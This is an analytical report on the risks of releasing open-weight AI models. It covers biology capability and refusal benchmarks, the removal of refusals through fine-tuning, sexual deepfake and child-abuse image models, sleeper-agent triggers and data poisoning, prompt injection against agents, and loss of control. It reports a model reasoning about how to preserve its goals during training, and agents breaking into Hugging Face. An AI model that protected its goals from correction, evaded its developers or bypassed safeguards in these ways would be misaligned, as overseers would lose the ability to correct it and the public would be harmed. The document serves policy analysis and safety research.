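| Practical skill | Suggests why an experiment failed | Troubleshooting tests and one large laboratory trial |
| Materials | Gives advice but cannot supply anything | Very little, and the trial left this step out |
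| Production | Gives advice when a process goes wrong | The trial covered only small amounts of a harmless virus |
| Release | Helps with planning | Almost none |

The last obstacle depends on the attacker. A novice lacks nearly everything, while a trained biologist may lack only some specialised know-how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises developers for often not stating what kind of attacker they assume when they test models, and calls on them to specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

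Most public tests concern biology. An infectious agent can spread far beyond where someone releases it, whereas a chemical does not reproduce, so the damage it does depends on how much the attacker can make. Much less is known about how far models help with chemical weapons.

### Tests of biological knowledge

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory work and what to do when it goes wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. A score of 33% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

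Open models now score well above the experts on this test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models, including the company's own model, Beam. Kimi K3 scored highest at 59.3%, Beam scored 48.5% and the weakest model scored 43.2%. Closed models passed the experts earlier. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a harder test of practical virology.

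These scores do not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model than without it. Reflection AI cautions that the molecular biology test covers answering questions, not planning or carrying out experiments. Experts also wrote the questions, in precise technical language. The test leaves out what a novice would have to do in a real laboratory: notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry out the advice by hand.

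The scores weaken the argument that models lack the knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out the models giving novices meaningful help.

### Which models answer dangerous questions

A knowledgeable model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses to answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 398 risky biology questions to 52 models. They thought models should refuse all of these when a member of the public asks, but answer some for verified scientists. They also asked 144 questions that any model should answer.

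The strictest closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the risky questions. The strictest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, while GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% and DeepSeek V3.1 refused 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also strict with harmless questions, answering only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

Some closed models also rarely refused risky questions; Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about one in ten. But the developer of a closed model can still change what it refuses after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions when the researchers first tested it and 73.5% in July 2026, by which time almost all its refusals came from a filter in Google's service. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on research tasks, likewise found that in most set-ups more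 refusals came from the provider's filter, which published weights don't include, than from the model itself.

If one model refuses a question, the user can also ask a more permissive one. DeepSeek V3.1 alone answered 95.2% of the risky questions at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the share only to 97.5%.

The grading did not check whether the answers were right, so Marshall and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on the information people could get, not as a measure of uplift. DeepSeek V3.1 is also an older model, and a model that complies with requests but gives wrong answers could waste an attacker's time.

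### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Marshall and colleagues tested only unaltered models. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also tested an altered version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what OpenAI did.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained it further, with access to the web, to be as good as possible at biology. They did the same separately for hacking.

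They then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

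The altered gpt-oss generally scored higher than the other open models, but often only slightly. On most tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biological capability of the models people could download, without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish them.

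The study is unusually thorough for an open release, but its comparisons were uneven. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. Also, o3 was no longer the most capable closed model. A month earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it did treat as High in biology, so the altered gpt-oss was probably further behind the best closed models than the comparison with o3 suggests. However, a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

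Wallace and colleagues warned that if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, a series of small, acceptable increases in danger could add up to an unacceptable risk. They therefore wanted developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well. The warning applies to Reflection AI, which rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" partly because it saw no material increase over comparable open models.

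### The evaluation of Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Researchers from the AI safety centre Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and several universities compared it with DeepSeek V3.2 and two leading closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, they found that Kimi K2.5 had "similar dual-use capabilities" to the closed models, meaning abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

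An expert on the team then reduced its refusals on HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. The altered model kept nearly all its abilities and would give detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. Those instructions may not be correct or workable, and Clark reports no attempt to check them in a laboratory.

Kimi K2.5 refused every request on HarmBench but was lax about weapons, refusing fewer than 30% of the specialised biology questions in *BioTIER*. HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, from harassment to cybercrime, and its questions have been public since 2024. Kimi K2.5's developer had probably trained it to recognise familiar harmful requests better than expert ones.

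Together, the two evaluations suggest that the situation changed within months. OpenAI defended gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it was no better than a closed model below the company's threshold. Kimi K2.5 resembled closed models from a period when developers were already adding special biological safeguards, but anyone could download it without them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence about practical skill comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

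The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off, which is close to what someone would get from an open model of the same ability.

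The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters: completed all core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actual: completed all core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual: grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Actual: grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

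AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It did seem to help people grow cells, and the AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps, with more people completing 21 of the 22 the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a factor below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

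The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. The AI users lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results therefore make a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. A real novice would face more obstacles than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project. However, a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks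 and use a newer model.

Earlier studies with people were smaller or tested only planning. In 2024, RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with just the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The models tested are now several generations old, and nobody had to carry out a plan, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

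### Specialised biological models

The main worry about language models is that they could help people do what experts already can. Biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. The worry with these models is that they might help a malicious expert create something more dangerous than what exists in nature.

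Many of these models are open because universities and research institutes build them and want others to check and extend the work. The models are often small enough to run cheaply. They don't converse with users, so safeguards that rely on refusing requests hardly apply. Restricting them would also directly affect medical research.

Some developers have instead withheld data from training. When the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, trained its DNA model Evo 2, it left out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The company EvolutionaryScale removed proteins from viruses and from officially listed dangerous agents before training the open version of its protein model ESM3, and kept larger versions closed. As with filtered language models, a skilled person with the missing data could train the model on it, though such a person would already know a good deal of biology.

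For now, biological models are hard for a novice to use, and their designs still have to work in a laboratory. Language models may make biological models easier to use by operating them for the user. Marshall and colleagues mention a test called ABLE, which measures how well language models use protein design tools. A government that assessed each kind of model separately could miss what someone can do with both together.

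### Are skill and materials still the bottleneck?

Sceptics think the debate exaggerates the importance of information. Textbooks, papers and videos already explain a great deal of biology, they argue, and the hard part is working with living material successfully. The trial supports them, since about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a free laboratory and supplies. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, also supports them. The cult tried and failed to cause mass deaths with biological agents before killing more than a dozen people with a nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995.

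Obtaining materials is a further barrier. Suppliers can refuse suspicious customers, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests. These checks work equally well whether the customer consulted an open model, a closed one or a library.

People who are more worried reply that troubleshooting is part of practical skill, and that models are now good at it. A beginner used to need an expert to explain why an experiment had failed. A downloaded model can do some of this at any hour, with no developer watching. Some of the weaknesses the models showed in the trial may also be temporary. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task the 2025 models often handled poorly for participants.

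The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may gain more from a model than novices do. Anthropic's assessments reflect this uncertainty. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic later placed a newer model, Opus 4.8, below its threshold for helping experts pursue novel biological weapons. They add that the company still guarded the model because it might help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons.

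Those who worry about this risk also argue that even if nearly everyone who tried failed, a single success with a contagious agent could kill a very large number of people. A small increase in the chance of success could then matter more than a large increase in ordinary crime, though how much weight to give such rare catastrophes is a separate dispute.

On current evidence, the sceptics are probably right about complete novices using 2025 models. Their case is weaker for trained people and newer models, because no comparable public trial has tested either. Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K2.5.

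## What other harms are blamed on open models?

The best-documented harm is the use of open image models to make sexual pictures of children and of real people who did not consent. Fraudsters and propagandists also use AI, but few investigators have established how much of the harm comes from open models. Open models can also carry faults into the products that companies build on them. The gravest fear is that a model could escape human control and nobody could recall its copies. No such case is known, so this fear rests on reasoning and laboratory observations.

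### Sexual images of children and real people

An image model turns a written description into a picture. If it has learned what children and sexual activity look like, it can combine the two into sexual images of children unless its developer prevents this. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer avoids a service's filters and account bans, and can also train the model to depict a particular person, using a few dozen photographs.

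*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed, filtered sexual images out of its training data, and blocked explicit requests and celebrity names. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of real people. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model's training data included pornography and some child abuse images, and users could easily switch off its filter. Altered versions soon became common tools for making sexual deepfakes, or realistic fake sexual images of real people.

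The two companies also handled their training data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing weights. A carefully filtered open model might have done much less harm.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025.

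The trend is less steady than these figures suggest. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14% above 2024's, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600 in 2025 while videos multiplied. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF warns that the number of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that many more open video models became available in 2025, which probably contributed to the jump in videos.

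AI-generated images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The real number is probably much higher, because analysts cannot see images that offenders keep on their own machines or share through encrypted networks. AI-generated images can also harm real people. Offenders have trained models on photographs of known victims, some of them now adults, and use the models to produce new scenes of abuse.

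The IWF describes open models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate such images. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models on offer, including some that imitated identified victims and child actors. Some forums ban members who try to use online services such as xAI's Grok, because the company could trace them.

This evidence comes from groups that care a great deal about anonymity. Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of classmates more often use "nudify" apps, which need no technical skill, though altered open models power many of these apps. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves in which they said at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The reports do not show which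 software the culprits used.

### How many deepfake models people can download

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to produce one person's likeness. At least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models, 96% depicted women.

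One download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, so these figures do not measure how many deepfakes people made. Many of the models may have had no sexual purpose. Their creators tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", although Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some creators hid a sexual purpose to stay within Civitai's rules.

Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. For the newest count, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight websites for image models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, including 935 that imitated real people and 1,105 that offered sexual content involving minors. Wang and colleagues searched for a short list of keywords and kept only models that openly advertised a harmful use, while Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with the "Celebrity" label, so the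 figure of 935 does not prove that deepfake models have become rarer since the Oxford count.

Banned models often remain available elsewhere. About 12% of the models that Wang and colleagues found were still accessible through an archive after the original website banned them. When Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, a large batch of its models appeared on the archive the next day. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a brief rise in the sharing of deepfake tools on 4chan about two months after Civitai removed its models of real people. This suggests some users moved to 4chan, but the timing could be a coincidence.

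Removal can still help, because a casual user is less likely to search an obscure archive than to click on a model that a popular website recommends. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even though determined people get past them.

Closed services have also caused this harm. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of real women and some children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. But xAI was then able to restrict the feature for everyone, which Stability AI could not do with copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

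The harm also comes mainly from a few image and video models, so limits on open text models such as GLM-5.2 would do little to reduce it. Alibaba's Wan models accounted for 62% of the sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of its content. They also made up 41% of the non-sexual ones, so Wan's general popularity explains part of the 62%.

In a poll published by the IWF, 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. For open image models, that would mainly mean choosing the training data carefully.

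### Why labels fail on privately run models

A company that runs an AI service can attach a record of origin to a picture the service produces. It can also add a watermark, either by hiding a faint pattern in the pixels or by adjusting a text model's choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. Watermarks usually come from software around the model, so someone who runs the model privately can leave them out. Developers can also try to build a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove it by altering the model.

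A law requiring labels would affect companies and honest users more than the people who most want to deceive. If people came to expect labels on AI-generated pictures, an unlabelled fake might look more convincing. Labels on the output of closed models are also unreliable, because people can take a screenshot of a picture or reword a text.

Labels can still help publishers prove where a genuine photograph came from, since this does not require forgers to cooperate.

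### Fraud, propaganda and extremist use

Tse and colleagues argue that the lack of reliable labels makes large-scale manipulation cheaper and harder to trace. This is a reasonable prediction about what open models make possible, but it does not measure how much manipulation has taken place. The count by Wang and colleagues gives a partial picture of what people build specialised image models for:

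| Advertised use | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Sex and nudity | About 18,100 |
| Copying protected characters and other intellectual property | 9,065 |
| Violence, gore and horror | About 940 |
| Imitating real people | 935 |
| Spam and deception | 58 |
| Political misinformation | 20 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 |

Some models appear in more than one row. The low figures at the bottom suggest that the uses listed there have not created a visible market like the one for sexual images. They do not show that fraudsters and extremists avoid open models, since a general image model can produce a fake photograph of a politician without special training, and an extremist group has little reason to advertise its tools on a public website.

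Some of the models for making sexual images are also used to advertise other businesses. Wang and colleagues found one campaign that used deepfake and pornographic models to promote a service for running large numbers of accounts on TikTok and the Chinese platform RedNote.

Propagandists have used open models in at least one well-documented case. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was writing articles with altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, which hid its activity from Western AI companies. The case is good evidence that propagandists value the privacy of open models. It doesn't show how many readers the articles persuaded, and the network could probably have continued with another model.

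AI-assisted fraud has caused large losses, but they are hard to trace to a particular type of model. In early 2024, criminals used fake video of senior colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Public accounts of the case do not identify the software they used. Criminals could commit similar fraud with closed services, stolen accounts or older face-swapping programs.

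Those who favour restrictions reply that data is lacking partly because the models are open, since the developer of an open model cannot count the fraudsters who use it. That is true, but it justifies better investigation more than an estimate of the damage. In 2019, people warned that GPT-2 would lead to large amounts of fake text, which did not visibly follow its release. Today's models produce far more convincing text, so that failed forecast is only weak evidence that current forecasts are wrong.

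### Safety training that wears off by accident

Companies that fine-tune a model for their own needs can weaken its refusals by accident, even if every training example is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

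The same experiment raised the share from about 5% to 32% in GPT-3.5, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The problem therefore comes from fine-tuning, and it also affects closed developers that sell fine-tuning. But they can test the altered model before the customer uses it or put a filter in front of it. With an open model, the company that does the fine-tuning has to repeat the safety tests itself, and a small company may not know that it needs to.

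Products also inherit the flaws of the models they are built on. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few models, they can all fail in the same way at once. Image models already show this concentration. About 79% of the harmful models whose origin Wang and colleagues could identify came from three families of base models.

Products that rely on one closed model can share a weakness too, but its developer can fix them all at once. Defenders of openness answer that a company using an open model can keep a version it has tested, so a developer's update won't change how its product behaves. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on whether the companies that use a model maintain it.

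### Hidden triggers

Someone who controls part of a model's training can teach it to behave normally until it encounters a particular word or situation. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

Planting a trigger may not require control of the whole training process. In 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a chosen phrase, and that the number needed barely changed as the models grew. However, the largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has, and producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging code.

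Both open and closed models learn from web pages that outsiders can tamper with. Open models have another weak point because anyone can alter a model and upload it under a familiar name. Users can reduce that risk by downloading from the original developer and checking that the file matches the original. These steps don't help if users distrust the developer itself, which is one reason American politicians worry about Chinese models.

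Outsiders can search open weights for triggers, but researchers have no reliable way to prove that a model contains none. Nobody seems to have publicly shown that a leading open-weight model contains a deliberately planted trigger. This is only partly reassuring, because a well-designed trigger would be hard to find.

### Political censorship

Political censorship in Chinese models is much easier to demonstrate. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. This bias is in the weights, so people who download a model get the bias too.

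Censorship may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses in about 19% of ordinary cases. When the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training.

In this case open weights make the fault easier to study and correct. CrowdStrike could run the model on its own machines, and the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 in early 2025 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Users of a closed censored model would have no such option. However, retraining a model to discuss Tiananmen Square may not remove every related fault, and few customers would think to test whether mentioning Tibet makes its code less secure.

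### Agents hijacked by planted instructions

An AI agent can read email, open documents and take actions for its user. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. A hijacked agent might send confidential files to a stranger, even though the user has done nothing wrong and nobody has altered the model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. The testers hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of the three kinds of material. For every combination of task and material, they used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in earlier trials. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

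CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks and improve them for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had filters around them, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the models themselves.

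Open models had done much worse a year earlier. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's R1 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious planted instructions as agents using leading American models. The result for GLM-5.2 suggests that better training can greatly improve an open model's resistance to such instructions.

Publishing the weights does give attackers one lasting advantage. They can practise on their own copy of the model for as long as they like without alerting anyone, then use an attack that works against a company whose agents run the same model. Attackers who practise on a closed service risk the developer noticing and blocking the attack. Defenders can also practise on an open model, but each company has to deploy its own protection.

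### Copies that nobody could recall

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop it. If this happened with an open model, copies would keep running on machines around the world, and some owners might never hear a warning or might ignore it.

In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. For example, a model might give the answers its trainers expected so that training would not change its goals.

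This kind of reasoning is far from escaping human control, but it matters because developers rely on training to correct a model's faults. A model that learned to protect itself from correction could seem safer than it was. If its developer had already published the weights, it could not withdraw them after someone discovered the problem.

Concordia AI and Z.ai nevertheless leave loss of control off the list of risks in their framework for open models. Tse and colleagues explain that there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights increases this risk compared with keeping a model closed. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they still count loss of control among the areas where a model could become too dangerous to release. Z.ai has a commercial interest in the question because it publishes GLM-5.3, but the claim about the evidence seems correct.

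Supporters of open models can point out that the best-known incidents so far, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved closed models. Anyone who runs an open model can also read its full reasoning and study its weights, so outsiders are more likely to discover bad behaviour early. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which cloud companies could switch off in an emergency.

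Supporters of restrictions answer that closed models may have caused the incidents because they are the most capable, and that open models reach similar abilities months later. They add that finding flaws early helps less if nobody can make users install a fix. Cloud companies would have to find every copy, including renamed ones, and could not reach hardware owned by a hostile government or criminal group. Supporters also think waiting for substantial evidence is risky because the first convincing evidence might be a disaster.

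Developers could also lose control of a model whose weights are private. Someone could steal the weights, and a model capable of evading its developer might also be able to copy itself to other machines. It is therefore unclear whether openness makes a loss of control more likely, though it would clearly make recovery harder.

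## How much risk does open release add, and what would restricting it cost?

Open release adds much more risk for some harms than for others. Open image models have made fake sexual images much easier to produce. Each new open-weight language model seems to make hacking somewhat easier, and nobody has measured how much such models add to the danger of biological weapons. A single release rarely adds much risk, but a series of them can. Restrictions would also do harm, mainly to researchers, small companies, people who defend against attacks, and countries that can't build their own models. How much harm they do depends on whether a government holds back a few very capable models or discourages open release in general.

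### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If people can learn how a virus spreads equally well from an encyclopaedia, a downloaded model that explains it adds almost no risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its method for judging open models on this comparison. Its 25 authors were mainly academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in openness.

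Researchers proposed a six-step method for assessing the risk that open models add, and tried it on two kinds of misuse in early 2024. They were reacting to studies that reported what open models could do but not what people could already do without them. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they called one such study, from MIT, a "cautionary tale".

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
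|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would misuse the model, and how? | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups | People targeting acquaintances or celebrities, often in online groups |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers had used automated tools for years | Face-swapping software already existed, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove the images, but the software has spread widely |
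| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful misuse | Non-experts can easily depict a specific person, and there are documented victims |
| 5. How easily can society defend itself? | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can withdraw models that run on a phone, but websites can remove specialised versions |
| 6. What is uncertain or assumed? | That defenders will keep up as models improve | That people will go on misusing old models even if new ones are safer |

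Kapoor and colleagues judged that open release added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making sexual images. Their judgement about images has held up well. The evidence on hacking has since changed. By November 2026, the FBI was reporting attackers who relied mainly on DeepSeek's models.

The researchers also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found gaps in six. They pointed out that these gaps don't make the six studies wrong. The gaps also don't show that the added risk is small, because nobody had measured it properly.

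How much risk open release adds also depends on what the model is compared with. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly able to help people build weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests of ability, as Özcan and colleagues noted. R1 seemed to add nothing to what Opus 4 could do, but it may have added something important to what Opus 4 would do for a member of the public. The tests did not measure weapons-related skills, however.

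Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the six steps as a complete rule for deciding whether to publish. The method covers only threats that people have already thought of and leaves out the possibility of AI escaping human control. It also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model.

### What the release of GLM-5.2 changed

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good test case because British and American government institutes both examined it. Suppose a criminal group with some technical skill wants to break into company networks and can afford to rent servers. It would need the servers to run the model, which has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

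Before June 2026, this group could already use more capable closed models, if it could get past their safeguards. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41% with their filters off, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The group could also download DeepSeek V4-Pro, which CAISI estimated would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GLM-5.2 solved 39%.

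The release of GLM-5.2 therefore did not raise the highest level of hacking skill available to the group. It gave them a model that no company could cut off and that was somewhat better than V4-Pro. The improvement was larger on long attacks, where AISI found GLM-5.2 clearly ahead.

For risk, dependable access to a model can matter more than a high benchmark score. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," according to The Next Web.

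Many attackers apparently did not think it was worth paying more for GLM-5.2, even though it was more capable than the DeepSeek models that the FBI found on attackers' systems. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the DeepSeek models were far cheaper still.

Publishing the weights was also only part of the change. Z.ai gave its paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on June 13, three days before it released the weights. If it had never released them, criminals could still have used the model, but Z.ai could have monitored them and cut them off. It could have done the same to defenders, who would also have depended on it for access.

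Nobody has publicly counted the attacks that used GLM-5.2 or established how many of the attackers would otherwise have used V4-Pro or a stolen account. CAISI did not test altered copies. No public trial seems to have measured how much better people hack with GLM-5.2 than without it, or whether it helps anyone do biology in a laboratory. The evidence suggests that open release adds modestly to the risk from hacking, but it is too limited to support an estimate for biology.

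### How small additions add up

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for only a few weeks. In July, CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored higher on ExploitBench, at 32%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. Anyone assessing Kimi K3 could truthfully say that people already had GLM-5.2, and could later say the same of Kimi K3 when assessing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases compound. Suppose developers may publish a model if it raises some risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. Five releases in a row could each add 10% and pass, but together they would raise the risk by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

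The method also works poorly when two developers publish equally capable models in the same month. Each can correctly say that its own release added almost nothing, because the other model was available anyway. But the public has still gained an ability for which neither developer takes responsibility.

OpenAI's researchers warned of this accumulation when they assessed gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised the company in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for comparing its model with "a moving target". Developers could instead compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, or agree on an absolute limit on how dangerous an open model may be.

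However, defences also improve between releases, so total risk does not have to rise as models get better. Once five dangerous models are public, withholding a sixth does little to reduce the risk from the first five. The accumulation of risk is therefore a better argument for agreeing common limits before the models exist than for blaming whichever company publishes last.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

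In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a way to set such limits. Tse and colleagues compare the danger a release creates with the harm a society can absorb.

One way to estimate the danger is to weigh three factors against societal resilience. The deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee them. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like those of an AI company. The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, especially any skill that an attacker would otherwise lack. Societal resilience includes secure computer networks, checks on DNA orders and a public that can recognise false information.

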